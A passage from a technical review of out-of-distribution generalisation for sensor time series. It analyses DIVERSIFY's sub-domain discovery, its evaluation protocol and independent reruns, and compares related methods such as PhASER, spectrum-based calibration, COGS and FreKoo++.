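| Spurious agreement in the second half | Invariant agreement | ERM | EIIL | ZIN with time | IRM with true domains |
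|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

ZIN comes within a point of IRM without being given the boundary. In a similar experiment where the correlation varied along one of two map coordinates, the lowest accuracy depended heavily on the choice of $Z$. It was 77.2% with the relevant coordinate and 16.8% with the irrelevant one. When $\rho$ received the inputs themselves instead of any extra information, it was 26.0%.

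One test used real satellite time series. The classifier had to recognise six types of land cover, with Africa as the unseen region. ERM scored 58.3% and EIIL 64.8%. ZIN scored 66.1% with latitude and longitude as $Z$, and 62.5% with climate variables as $Z$. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score to the first condition, since climate helps to predict land cover directly. ZIN's best score is only 1.3 percentage points above EIIL's, so this result is weaker evidence for the value of extra information than the synthetic ones.

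The first condition also limits the use of time in sensor recordings. In the wind-tunnel recordings, the date nearly determines the gas, and in the EMG recordings, the number of seconds into a series reveals much about the gesture. The wearer's identity or the series number would be a better choice for the EMG recordings, because every wearer performed the same basic gestures in both series. Datasets often contain such information until someone removes it. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling examples from different sources, a routine step in preparing data, destroys the evidence of which correlations are stable.

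Time can also be used as a softer constraint. *Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning* (2024) infers domains by fitting a separate regressor to each and reassigning the data, while encouraging neighbouring stretches of a series to have similar domains. This limits how far the split can follow random noise, a safeguard that DIVERSIFY lacks.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove the same kind of impossibility for graph data and propose assumptions in place of extra information. They assume that every spurious feature varies between the training domains, and that either the invariant or the spurious feature is the stronger predictor in all of them. They say these assumptions resolve the counterexample in *ZIN*, but both processes in the two-feature example satisfy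 them, because the spurious feature is stronger in both domains of one process and the invariant feature is stronger in both domains of the other. One still has to know which case applies. Chen and colleagues partly supply this knowledge through an assistant model, but they must assume that the model is sensitive to changes of domain, and the pooled data cannot confirm this assumption either.

### How far the theorem reaches under covariate shift

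AdaRNN assumes that $P(y\mid x)$ never changes, and the two-feature example violates this. When $X_1$ is invariant and the two features disagree, $X_1$ is right 43% of the time in domain 1 and 25% in domain 2, so the same inputs have different label probabilities in the two domains. This cannot happen under covariate shift in the full input, so the theorem does not refute a method on data where that assumption holds.

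In that case, however, the complete input is already an invariant feature, so invariant learning has nothing further to find. Krueger and colleagues make this point and do not expect IRM to improve on ERM. The remaining problem is that training data are sparse in some regions. Giving those regions more weight can help. AdaRNN does this when it weights short and long periods equally.

Covariate shift does not determine how the signal relates to the gesture outside the range of the training data. If amplitude and the ratio between two sensors both predict the gesture perfectly for every training wearer, covariate shift guarantees only that some fixed rule connects signal and gesture, not which of the two will still predict the gesture for a wearer with a much stronger signal. Matching sub-domains of different amplitude assumes that the ratio will. The impossibility theorem does not rule this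 out, but Proposition 2.1 does not prove it.

If a shortcut reverses, the theorem fully applies to DIVERSIFY. DIVERSIFY assigns sub-domains using the windows, the gesture labels and random starting weights, none of which distinguishes the two processes. It must therefore fail on at least one of them, however many sub-domains it uses. Because the theorem concerns all possible processes, it doesn't settle whether DIVERSIFY's inductive biases suit the recordings people actually collect.

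The theorem does not apply to AdaRNN, because AdaRNN is given the order of the data, but it makes little use of that order. Its search compares inputs between periods but not how those inputs relate to the label. Even if AdaRNN placed the boundary correctly in the two-feature example, its matching penalty would be zero for either feature alone, as in Spurious-Fourier, and the prediction loss would be lower with $X_2$ under both processes.

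## What the authors' own experiments show

Lu and colleagues tested DIVERSIFY on seven datasets, and it had the highest average accuracy in every comparison they report. It is less clear how much of that lead comes from finding sub-domains.

### Seven datasets and four kinds of shift

| Dataset | People | Classes | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMG | 36 | 6 gestures | Bracelet with eight muscle sensors |
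| Speech Commands | 2,618 | 10 spoken words | One-second audio clips |
| WESAD | 15 | 4 states, including stress | Chest-worn heart, skin, muscle, breathing, temperature and motion sensors |
| DSADS | 8 | 19 activities | Motion sensors at five places on the body |
| USC-HAD | 14 | 12 activities | Motion sensors on the hip |
| UCI-HAR | 30 | 6 activities | Phone worn at the waist |
| PAMAP | 9 | 18 activities | Three motion sensors |

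In the cross-person setting, Lu and colleagues divided the people in a dataset into four groups, trained on three and tested on the fourth. They did this for EMG, WESAD and three of the four activity datasets, leaving out UCI-HAR because ERM already did well on it. In the cross-position setting, they held out one of the five body positions in DSADS. In the cross-dataset setting, they combined all four activity datasets, kept only the six activities common to all of them, and held out one dataset at a time. In the last setting, they trained the classifier on one person and tested it on another, using four such pairs in each of three datasets.

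The baselines include ERM, DANN, CORAL, GroupDRO and AdaRNN. Lu and colleagues added four more:

- Mixup trains on weighted averages of pairs of windows and their labels.
- RSC suppresses the features a network relies on most, so that it has to use others.
- ANDMask changes a weight only where the training domains agree on the direction.
- GILE, designed for activity recognition, separates domain-specific features from general ones.

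All methods except GILE and AdaRNN use the same small network with two convolutional blocks. Lu and colleagues trained for at most 150 epochs, set aside a fifth of the training data for validation and averaged the results of three trials.

Methods that need domain labels used the group numbers, while DIVERSIFY inferred its own split. The labels were a limited advantage because matching groups of nine EMG wearers leaves most of the variation between individuals in place. DANN with these labels did slightly worse than ERM (66.9% against 67.4%). Treating each of the 27 training wearers as a separate domain would have been a stronger comparison.

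### Large gains over ERM, smaller ones over the runner-up

| Setting | ERM | Best other method | DIVERSIFY | Lead over best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMG, cross-person | 67.4% | 75.8% (AdaRNN) | 77.1% | 1.3 |
| Activities, cross-person | 75.7% | 78.6% (Mixup) | 81.0% | 2.4 |
| Activities, cross-position | 30.6% | 36.0% (Mixup) | 37.4% | 1.4 |
| Activities, cross-dataset | 33.3% | 41.2% (DANN) | 51.1% | 9.9 |
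| Activities, one person to another | 50.2% | 55.9% (RSC) | 61.7% | 5.8 |

On EMG, GroupDRO was the best of the other methods that used the same backbone as DIVERSIFY, at 72.8%. On WESAD, Lu and colleagues report that DIVERSIFY beat the other methods by more than 8 points. On Speech Commands, it beat GroupDRO by just over 1 point with the small network and by about 0.6 points with a stronger network designed for speech.

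DIVERSIFY beat ERM on all 25 held-out domains covered by the first four rows of the table. Random variation is unlikely to produce such a consistent advantage.

DIVERSIFY's leads over the next-best method are less secure. In the cross-position setting, almost all of its lead over Mixup comes from one of the five positions, where it scored 44.5% and Mixup scored 37.5%. Similarly, most of its 9.9-point lead over DANN comes from two of the four held-out datasets.

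In cross-person activity recognition, DIVERSIFY came first in only six of the 12 groups, but it was never more than 2.4 points behind the winner. Its rivals were less consistent. AdaRNN, for example, came second on EMG but averaged 73.2% on activity recognition, below ERM.

### A better backbone gains as much

Lu and colleagues repeated the EMG experiment with other networks. The table leaves out AdaRNN, which has its own backbone.

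| Backbone | ERM | Best other method | DIVERSIFY | Gain over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer | 62.3% | 71.4% (CORAL) | 74.0% | 11.7 |
| Two convolutional layers | 67.4% | 72.8% (GroupDRO) | 77.1% | 9.7 |
| Four convolutional layers | 68.4% | 73.0% (GroupDRO) | 79.0% | 10.6 |
| Transformer | 77.4% | 78.1% (GroupDRO) | 80.2% | 2.8 |

Replacing the two-layer network with a Transformer raised ERM's accuracy by 10 points, slightly more than switching from ERM to DIVERSIFY did on the two-layer network.

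The two improvements overlap. With a Transformer, DIVERSIFY gained only 2.8 points over ERM, partly because there were fewer errors to remove. But it also removed a smaller share of them, 12% compared with 30% on the two-layer network. The Transformer may already learn features that vary less between wearers. Alternatively, the two-layer network may be too weak for the task, in which case DIVERSIFY's extra training steps could help for reasons unrelated to new wearers. Comparing accuracy on unseen windows from the training wearers would help separate these explanations.

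Even so, DIVERSIFY with a Transformer beat ERM on all four groups of wearers, by 1.7 to 3.9 points. It makes sense for someone building a gesture interface to improve the backbone first, then test whether DIVERSIFY still helps.

### How the protocol affects the numbers

Lu and colleagues say they used training-domain validation, which chooses settings without using data from the test wearers. But they also write that they tuned $K$, the number of sub-domains, "to record the best OOD performance". Taken literally, this means they chose $K$ by its test results (oracle selection), which a real user cannot do.

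A simple calculation gives an idea of the possible bias. They searched values of $K$ from 2 to 10. Suppose that $K$ made no difference at all and that the nine results varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the nine would then exceed their average by about 1.5 points, which is more than DIVERSIFY's lead over AdaRNN on EMG or over Mixup in the cross-position setting. Choosing $K$ separately for each test group, as in the released EMG settings, increases the bias, because a single group's accuracy varies more than an average over four. (One of those settings, $K=20$, is also outside the stated range.)

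This bias cannot plausibly explain a 10-point gain over ERM, because Lu, Zhu and Wang found in *HAROOD* that choosing settings on the test domain added nearly 2 points on average. DIVERSIFY also performed well on EMG over a wide range of values when Lu and colleagues varied its main settings one at a time.

The main tables give no error bars, but one comparison in them shows how much scores can vary between equivalent methods. The one-person-to-another setting has only one training group, so GroupDRO's objective is identical to ERM's. Their averages agree on DSADS and PAMAP, but on USC-HAD GroupDRO scored 48.0% and ERM 46.2%. That 1.8-point difference can come only from random variation or tuning, and leads of 1 or 2 points elsewhere in the tables could have the same causes.

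In most of the datasets, neighbouring windows overlap by half. This does not leak data from the test wearers into training, because their windows overlap only with each other. But if the 80/20 split between training and validation was made at random by window, 96% of validation windows overlap with at least one training window. Validation accuracy is then a poor guide to performance on new wearers. If the baselines relied on it while DIVERSIFY's $K$ was tuned on the test wearers, the overlap would widen DIVERSIFY's lead.

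Speech Commands has a more basic problem, because Lu and colleagues split its recordings at random into training, validation and test sets. They used ten words, with about 13 recordings per speaker. If half of a speaker's recordings go into training, a given test recording has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of coming from a voice absent from training. The small gains on this dataset therefore reflect ordinary accuracy rather than OOD generalisation.

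Results also vary widely between papers. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Domain-invariant Feature Exploration for Domain Generalization*, likewise divided the 36 EMG wearers into four groups of nine, but their ERM baseline averaged 58.0%, compared with 67.4% in the DIVERSIFY experiments. The difference is almost as large as DIVERSIFY's gain over ERM. The difference could come from different groups, gestures or training settings, and it makes comparisons across papers unreliable.

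### Ablations and a missing control

Lu and colleagues also changed parts of DIVERSIFY to see whether each was necessary. Accuracy fell when step 3 assigned sub-domains from features that still contained gesture information. It also fell when step 2 trained the feature extractor on sub-domain numbers alone or gesture labels alone, instead of the combination. Increasing $K$ did not always improve accuracy.

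These results support the design of the individual steps, but they do not test the central idea that the sub-domains should differ as much as possible. Testing that idea would require keeping the network and the training steps but replacing DIVERSIFY's sub-domain numbers with random ones. A second useful control would use the wearers' identities, much as Matsuura and Harada compared their clusters of images with the true styles.

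The comparison with DANN can't show whether DIVERSIFY's way of splitting the data improves accuracy, because the two methods differ in other ways. DIVERSIFY trains its feature extractor on combined labels and keeps the reversed gradient from reaching it, while DANN does neither. Either difference could improve accuracy regardless of the split. AdaRNN also kept most of its gain at one air-quality station when the data was split at random.

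### Are the sub-domains real?

Lu and colleagues present three kinds of evidence that DIVERSIFY finds distributions that exist in the data. The method divided one person's walking data in USC-HAD into more than one sub-domain, and the EMG recordings of several people into three. The $\mathcal H$-divergence between its sub-domains was larger than between the original groups of people on both EMG and PAMAP. In two-dimensional plots of the features, the original groups are mixed together, while the new sub-domains are well separated.

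None of this is strong evidence, because DIVERSIFY can produce well-separated groups even from a single distribution. The comparison with the original groups is also uneven, since nobody chose those groups to differ from one another.

For walking, a possible alternative explanation is that the two-second windows in USC-HAD can begin at any point in a stride. Windows that begin as the foot lands may look different from those that begin in mid-swing, and a clustering algorithm could separate them even if the person's gait never changed.

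Information that the algorithm did not use would provide better evidence. If one sub-domain contained mostly late windows, or windows recorded after the sensor had slipped, the split would match a difference in when or how the data were recorded. It would also help to know whether different random starting weights lead to similar sub-domains. The most direct test would be to run DIVERSIFY on simulated walking with fixed statistics and see whether it still splits the data into several well-separated distributions.

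In an appendix, Lu and colleagues call the latent distribution "just a notion to help understand our method" and write that they do not care what the distributions look like, as long as they are diverse and accuracy improves. That is reasonable for an engineering method, but it is hard to reconcile with presenting the sub-domains as proof that such distributions exist. The drop in accuracy when the same person returns on another day is much better evidence that one person's signals change.

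### Detecting unfamiliar classes

The extended DIVERSIFY paper, published in a journal in 2024, adds a second task. The test recordings come from new people, positions or datasets and include classes that were absent from training. The system has to classify windows from the classes it saw in training and flag the rest. The unseen class is a sideways tilt of the hand for EMG and stress for WESAD. For the activity datasets, the unseen classes are a few activities such as running, climbing stairs and rope jumping.

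Training works as before, with the unfamiliar classes left out. Afterwards, one of two standard scores measures how familiar a window looks. The simpler score is the probability that the classifier gives to its preferred class. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the window's features $z$ lie from the average $\mu_c$ of the nearest class, allowing for the usual spread $\Sigma$ of the features:

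$$M(x)=\max_c\;-(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

A low value suggests an unfamiliar class. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a familiar window scores higher than an unfamiliar one.

| Test | ERM, class probability | DIVERSIFY, class probability | ERM, distance | Best baseline, distance | DIVERSIFY, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMG | 0.549 | 0.708 | 0.493 | 0.643 | 0.784 |
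| WESAD | 0.497 | 0.772 | 0.597 | 0.779 | 0.887 |
| DSADS, cross-person | 0.668 | 0.824 | 0.655 | 0.736 | 0.939 |
| USC-HAD, cross-person | 0.155 | 0.375 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| PAMAP, cross-person | 0.460 | 0.750 | 0.746 | 0.883 | 0.904 |
| Cross-position | 0.422 | 0.546 | 0.879 | 0.879 | 0.919 |
| Cross-dataset | 0.400 | 0.602 | 0.557 | 0.752 | 0.855 |

DIVERSIFY has the highest AUC in every row with either score. It also has the highest average accuracy on the familiar classes, at 86.3% on EMG (70.1% for ERM) and 64.4% on WESAD (57.0% for ERM).

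The choice of score can matter far more than the training method. On USC-HAD, ERM's AUC is 0.155 with the class probability, so the network usually assigns higher probabilities to running and jumping, which were absent from its training data, than to the activities it was trained on. Switching to the distance raises ERM's AUC to 0.987, and DIVERSIFY adds less than 0.01 to that. But on EMG, the distance does not help ERM, and the improvement comes from DIVERSIFY's features.

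The extended paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which makes every method look good. ERM reaches 0.852 on EMG with the distance score, although its AUC of 0.493 is no better than guessing. The precision-recall figure is probably high because about five in six windows contain a familiar gesture, so even random scores would give a value near 0.83.

Two features of the design favour DIVERSIFY. Lu and colleagues again tuned $K$ for the best OOD performance, and they gave random labels to the baselines that need domain labels. Random labels contain no information about wearers, so these results cannot show that DIVERSIFY's sub-domains are better than real domains.

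But the random labels do provide part of the control that the ablations lack. On the familiar EMG gestures, the baselines scored 75.6% (DANN), 75.7% (GroupDRO) and 76.5% (CORAL), between 5 and 7 points above ERM. Since the labels were meaningless, these gains must come from something other than knowledge of the domains, such as a general regularising effect, better tuning or chance. On WESAD, CORAL and DANN scored below ERM. DIVERSIFY was still about 10 points ahead of CORAL on EMG, but some of its gain over ERM may have the same cause as the baselines' gains.

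### Reruns by other researchers

Later papers have used DIVERSIFY as a baseline. In *Tri-Level Navigator*, Jian, Yang and Jiao (2024) compared it with their own method, which fine-tunes the language model GPT-2 on time series. They gave most baselines, including DIVERSIFY, the same convolutional backbone and averaged three runs. Their method beat the second-best one by 2.8 points on HHAR (another activity dataset), 4.8 on PAMAP and 4.9 on WESAD, so DIVERSIFY trailed it by at least those margins. AdaRNN scored below ERM on all three datasets.

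In *COGS*, Song, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared DIVERSIFY with a method that tries to separate causal from non-causal variables. They used the same network for most methods, but it was not the one from the original experiments.

| Dataset | Original: ERM | Original: DIVERSIFY | Rerun: ERM | Rerun: DIVERSIFY | Rerun: AdaRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSADS | 80.3% | 88.2% | 78.1% | 81.1% | 80.6% |
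| USC-HAD | 69.7% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 69.0% | 70.6% |
| PAMAP | 77.1% | 80.8% | 48.6% | 50.9% | 56.5% |
| WESAD | – | – | 47.4% | 51.3% | 48.6% |

DIVERSIFY again did better than ERM on every dataset and on 13 of the 16 held-out groups, but its average gain over ERM on the three activity datasets shrank from 5.3 points to 2.8. It also no longer had a clear lead over other methods. AdaRNN beat it on USC-HAD and PAMAP, and DIVERSIFY came tenth of 14 methods on PAMAP. ERM's accuracy on PAMAP was 28 points lower than in the original experiments, so the two versions of that task must differ considerably.

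Neither rerun is a replication with the original network and settings. Both come from researchers with a competing method, who had less reason to tune DIVERSIFY carefully than its designers did. The designers' figures have the opposite bias. A reasonable estimate of the gain over ERM is 3 to 5 points for small networks on these activity datasets. An independent benchmark could narrow this range, but *HAROOD* does not include DIVERSIFY among its 16 methods, although it shares two authors with DIVERSIFY and reuses its convolutional network and EMG groups.

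## Methods that rely on signal structure, causes or the direction of drift

A new wearer may differ from the training wearers in ways that no division of the training data reveals. Several methods therefore rely on an assumption about the frequencies in a signal, the hidden variables that generate it, or the direction in which its distribution has been moving, instead of searching for the most dissimilar parts of the data.

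### Varying the phase of a signal

One can write any recording as a sum of waves, each with a frequency, a magnitude and a phase, which is the point in its cycle where the wave starts. In *Phase-driven Domain Generalizable Learning for Nonstationary Time Series*, Mohapatra, Wang and Zhu (2024) propose PhASER. They assume that the way a signal's statistics change over time is closely linked to phase, so changing the phase should expose the classifier to more kinds of non-stationarity than the recordings contain. Like DIVERSIFY, PhASER needs no domain labels.

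PhASER changes the phase with the Hilbert transform, which delays every wave by a quarter of its own cycle. For example, it turns $\cos t+\cos 2t$ into $\sin t+\sin 2t$. Both waves keep their magnitude, but the highest value of the sum drops from 2 to 1.76 and moves from the start of the cycle to about a seventh of the way through. PhASER adds a transformed copy of every training window, with the same label.

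The network then computes a spectrum for successive short segments of each window and passes the magnitudes and phases to separate encoders. In a small test on WISDM, an activity dataset, separate encoders gave 85% accuracy, compared with 73% for a single encoder given both, 81% for magnitudes alone and 62% for phases alone. A shortcut connection adds the phase features again near the end of the network, because the layers in between gradually lose information about non-stationarity.

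The table shows accuracy on people absent from training. BCResNet is a network designed for audio that also works on spectra.

| Task | ERM | BCResNet | DIVERSIFY | PhASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, WISDM | 53% | 79% | 82% | 85% |
| Activities, HHAR | 47% | 70% | 77% | 87% |
| Activities, UCI-HAR | 70% | 80% | 89% | 95% |
| HHAR, trained on one person | 42% | 43% | 53% | 64% |
| Sleep staging | 47% | 80% | 73% | 82% |
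| EMG gestures | 54% | 64% | 75% | 76% |

ERM does unusually badly in these experiments. On EMG, for example, it falls short of the 67.4% it scored in Lu and colleagues' tests. DIVERSIFY is a better baseline because its EMG result is close to its original 77.1%. PhASER's lead over DIVERSIFY ranges from 1 point on EMG to 11 points when training on one person. In sleep staging, BCResNet comes within 2 points of PhASER, which suggests that most of the benefit there comes simply from using spectra.

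When Mohapatra and colleagues removed the transformed copies, accuracy fell from 86% to 81% on WISDM and from 69% to 61% on EMG. Keeping the copies but feeding no phase into the network gave 83% and 66%, so the extra training data seem to matter more than the phase encoder.

The copies may help because the Hilbert transform removes the constant part of a signal, which is a simpler explanation than phase. In accelerometer data, this part is mostly gravity and shows how the phone was oriented. Unless preprocessing has already removed it, half the training windows lack this orientation information, so the classifier learns to depend less on how each person carries the phone. Training on copies with only the mean removed would test this explanation.

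PhASER's theory gives the method limited support. Its error bound covers only targets that are mixtures of the training domains, which is the easiest case. A second theorem proves that the Hilbert transform changes a signal's non-stationary statistics, but it does not prove that the new statistics resemble those of a new wearer.

PhASER should do poorly when the shape of a wave determines the label. Mohapatra and colleagues warn that changing the shape of physiological signals can be harmful, but PhASER's transform turns a single upward spike into a dip followed by a peak. In a heartbeat, a change like that could distinguish a healthy trace from an abnormal one.

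### Aligning only signals with similar spectra

Distribution matching treats all windows as comparable. Li, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Time Series Domain Generalization via Structure-Stratified Calibration*, argue that this fails when datasets contain different kinds of dynamics, because matching then pairs signals that don't correspond to each other. By "structure" they mean the stable pattern of a signal's spectrum, such as where its peaks lie.

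Their method clusters the data, as DIVERSIFY does, but it leaves the differences between clusters alone and evens out the windows within each cluster:

1. Train a temporary network with ERM, compute the power spectrum of its features for every window, and group the spectra with k-means.
2. For each cluster, average the amplitude at every frequency. The square of this average is the cluster's reference spectrum.
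3. Discard the temporary network and train a new one. For each window, find the nearest reference, rescale the amplitudes of the features to it, keep the phases, and classify the result.

Suppose two windows in a cluster have power 1 and 9 at some frequency. Their amplitudes are 1 and 3, the average is 2, and the reference power is 4. Calibration gives both windows the same amplitude. (The printed formula rescales to the square root of the reference power, which changes the common level but not the principle.)

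This is a drastic step. If the method used each window's exact spectrum, all windows in a cluster would have identical amplitudes, and the classifier could use only the phases and the choice of reference. But the method smooths the power estimate, so some finer differences remain.

For sleep staging, Li and colleagues trained on five public datasets and tested on six others, without using any of the six for training or tuning. They also held out each of the five training datasets in turn. The scores are macro-F1 in percent, averaged over five runs. The last three rows differ only in how the method groups windows before calibrating them.

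| Method | Held-out training datasets | Six unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 59.8 | 70.3 |
| IRM | 56.5 | 66.7 |
| MMD | 62.8 | 71.2 |
| One reference for all windows | 66.4 | 71.1 |
| One reference per dataset | 63.1 | 73.9 |
| One reference per cluster | 69.4 | 75.1 |

On the unseen datasets, matching with the MMD scores less than 1 point above the baseline, and IRM scores almost 4 points below it. Calibration within clusters scores about 5 points above the baseline, and it beats the baseline, MMD and IRM on all six datasets.

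Grouping by dataset provides three-quarters of that gain and did better than clustering on two of the six. The remaining 1.2 points are roughly equal to the standard deviation between runs. The evidence for clustering by spectrum is clearer when a training dataset is held out, because it then leads by 6 points.

The same method raised the average score for detecting irregular heartbeats from 73.2 to 81.3, while MMD lowered it to 65.4. For activity recognition, the method scored 94.4, but IRM came close with 91.8 and scored higher on one of the four datasets.

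Calibration depends on assigning each window to a suitable cluster. A new recording always receives the nearest reference, even if it resembles none of them. Drift can also move a window from one cluster to another. As a muscle tires, for example, the same gesture might match one reference early in a session and another later. Li and colleagues leave time-varying spectra to future work.

### Looking for the causes of the label

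COGS tries to recover the hidden variables behind a signal and classify with only some of them. In an example from Song and colleagues, a patient's blood oxygen affects the risk of respiratory failure in every hospital. The hospital's identity also predicts the outcome, but only because hospitals treat patients differently.

They assume that the sensor readings $x_t$ at time $t$ come from hidden variables $z_t$, and that each hidden variable follows from earlier ones:

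$$x_t=g(z_t),\qquad z_{t,i}=h_i\big(\mathrm{pa}(z_{t,i}),\,\theta_d,\,\epsilon_{t,i}\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}(z_{t,i})$ are the earlier values that influence variable $i$, $\theta_d$ is a setting that stays constant within domain $d$ and differs between domains, and $\epsilon_{t,i}$ is noise. Three structural priors restrict this model:

- The function $g$ is invertible, so the readings at one moment determine all the hidden variables. One sensor over two muscles would violate this, because forces of 1 and 3 give the same total as 3 and 1.
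- Hidden variables influence each other only after a delay. If the sensors record too slowly, an influence can arrive within a single time step.
- The noise terms are independent. A knock that disturbs several hidden variables at once breaks this condition.

These priors alone do not identify the hidden variables. For example, ignoring time, suppose two of them are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. An algorithm might return their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. These are also independent with variance 1, so the mistake cannot be detected from the data. If the first variable has variance 4 in a second domain, the scaled sum and difference have covariance $(4-1)/2=1.5$ there. They are no longer independent, so the algorithm can reject them.

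COGS relies on a theorem of this kind for time series, which Yao, Chen and Zhang proved in *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022). The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) explains that when the dynamics stay fixed, the information has to come from differences in how each variable depends on the past. Changes between domains can supply more information if the dynamics vary in enough independent ways. Song and colleagues describe this requirement informally as a relatively large number of distinct domains.

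Even then, the result determines the variables only up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each. *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data* (2021) defines this standard. For instance, an algorithm might recover the cube of a muscle's force instead of the force itself, and could not tell which muscle it came from.

The theorem also assumes known domain labels, which COGS does not have. *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning under Unknown Nonstationarity* (2023) had already dealt with missing labels by assuming that the domain is a hidden state whose next value depends only on the current one. COGS uses clustering instead. Each training epoch has two stages:

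1. Given the current domain labels, the network estimates the hidden variables and learns, for each one, the probability that it is a cause of the label. It samples a selection from these probabilities and classifies using only the selected variables. The loss includes the V-REx penalty on differences in risk between domains and a penalty on selecting many variables.
2. The remaining variables, which the network currently judges non-causal, go to a second feature extractor. K-means groups the resulting features, and each window receives the label of the most similar group.

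The two stages depend on each other, since correct domains help to find the causes and vice versa, but training starts with neither. Song and colleagues prove that the selection converges to the true causes under further assumptions. The impossibility theorem makes some such assumptions unavoidable, because COGS receives only windows and class labels. The structural priors describe how the signal arises but do not specify which hidden variables keep the same relation to the label, so that information has to come from the inferred domains.

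COGS defines causal variables as those that directly influence the label. This makes sense in the blood-oxygen example, but when the label is a gesture or an activity, it causes the sensor signal, so the signal may contain no true causes of the label. The penalties favour variables that predict the label equally well in every inferred domain, which is useful whether or not those variables are causes.

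COGS had the highest average accuracy on all four datasets in Song and colleagues' comparison. Its lead over the next-best method was 0.6 points on USC-HAD, 1.4 on DSADS, 2.5 on WESAD and 4.1 on PAMAP. The ablation shows where the gains over ERM come from. (The full method's scores differ slightly from the main results on two of the datasets.)

| Version | PAMAP | USC-HAD | WESAD |
|---|---|---|---|
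| ERM | 48.6% | 65.9% | 47.4% |
| All hidden variables, supplied domains | 53.8% | 66.7% | 50.4% |
| Selected variables, supplied domains | 55.9% | 67.4% | 52.0% |
| Selected variables, inferred domains | 60.1% | 71.2% | 58.1% |

Causal variable selection adds about 1 to 2 points, while replacing the supplied domains with inferred latent sub-domains adds 4 to 6. The larger gain supports DIVERSIFY's premise that the supplied domains are too coarse, but ruling out a general regularising effect would require a run with random domain labels.

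### Treating dated domains as a path

AdaRNN uses the order of a series only to find its periods, whereas temporal domain generalisation uses it to predict what comes next. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) describes this setting as a special case of domain generalisation in which each time stamp is a domain, the domains are ordered, and the goal is to do well at future time stamps without data from them.

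A common approach is to fit a model to each dated domain, treat the models' parameters as points on a path, and extend the path. Unlike distribution matching, this can handle concept shift, where the relation between signal and label changes, as long as the change follows a pattern. It requires labelled data from many dates.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FreKoo++*, extend the path with a sum of simple motions. Their approach borrows from Koopman theory, which describes a complicated process through quantities that evolve linearly. Let $\theta(t_i)$ be the parameters fitted to the domain at time $t_i$. An encoder compresses them into a vector $z(t_i)$ of 32 numbers, and the method approximates the path of this vector by 32 "modes":

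$$z(t)\approx\sum_{k}e^{\sigma_k t}\big[\mathrm{Re}(a_k)\cos\omega_k t-\mathrm{Im}(a_k)\sin\omega_k t\big].$$

For each mode, $\omega_k$ is the frequency, $\sigma_k$ the rate of growth (or decay, if negative), and $a_k$ the size and starting point. A mode with $\omega_k=0$ describes a steady trend. The formula gives a value for any $t$, so the dates need not be evenly spaced.

Some modes reflect lasting drift and others only noise in particular domains. To separate them, FreKoo++ gives each mode a weight between 0 and 1,

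$$w_k=s\big(-\kappa_f(|\omega_k|-f_0)\big)\;s\big(-\kappa_d(-\sigma_k-d_0)\big),\qquad s(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The weight is close to 1 for slow modes that decay little and close to 0 for fast or short-lived ones. Training adjusts the thresholds $f_0$ and $d_0$, and $\kappa_f$ and $\kappa_d$ set how sharp they are. The weighted sum of modes is the persistent part $z_{\text{per}}$, and the rest is the transient part $z_{\text{tr}}$.

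To predict a model for a future time $t_s$, the method moves the persistent part forward and leaves the transient part as it was at the last observed time $t_T$:

$$\hat z(t_s)=z_{\text{per}}(t_s)+z_{\text{tr}}(t_T).$$

A decoder then turns $\hat z(t_s)$ back into parameters. During training, the method makes the same kind of forecast for past domains, predicting each domain's vector from the persistent part at that date and the transient part at the previous date. Other loss terms keep the classifiers and the decoder's reconstructions accurate, penalise persistent modes that grow, shrink the transient modes and discourage equal weights for all modes.

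For example, one number in $z$ might be the sum of a 20-week cycle of size 2 and a three-week fluctuation of size 0.5, both peaking in week 0. The training domains cover weeks 0 to 15. If the weights are almost exactly 1 for the cycle and 0 for the fluctuation, the forecast for week 20 is 2.5, with the cycle back at 2 and the fluctuation held at its week-15 value of 0.5. The true value is 1.75, because the fluctuation has moved to −0.25. Keeping the week-15 model would give 0.5.

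Yu and colleagues prove a bound on how such errors grow. If no mode grows, the error of the persistent part after a time $\Delta$ is at most

$$\varepsilon_b+B\,\Delta\,\varepsilon_\lambda,$$

where $\varepsilon_b$ is the total error in the modes' sizes at the last observation, $\varepsilon_\lambda$ the total error in their frequencies and decay rates, and $B$ a limit on their true size. If the method mistook the 20-week cycle for one of 21 weeks, the second term would be 0.3 after ten weeks and 3 after a hundred. With growing modes the bound increases exponentially. It also assumes that the true path consists of such modes and that they continue unchanged, which is the assumption most in doubt in practice.

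### Results on dated images, text and tables

The table gives results for domains with irregular dates. Koodos is an earlier method that also models the path in continuous time. Lower scores are better on every dataset except Twitter.

| Dataset | Input | Measure | ERM | Latest domain only | Koodos | FreKoo++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-Moons | Points in a plane | Error rate | 13.5% | 55.7% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
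| Rotated MNIST | Images of digits | Error rate | 6.6% | 74.2% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Yearbook | School portraits | Error rate | 8.6% | 11.3% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| Twitter | Word frequencies | AUC | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Cyclone | Satellite images | Mean error | 18.7 | 22.3 | 16.4 | 16.0 |
| House | Property features | Mean error | 19.9 | 20.6 | 9.0 | 8.8 |

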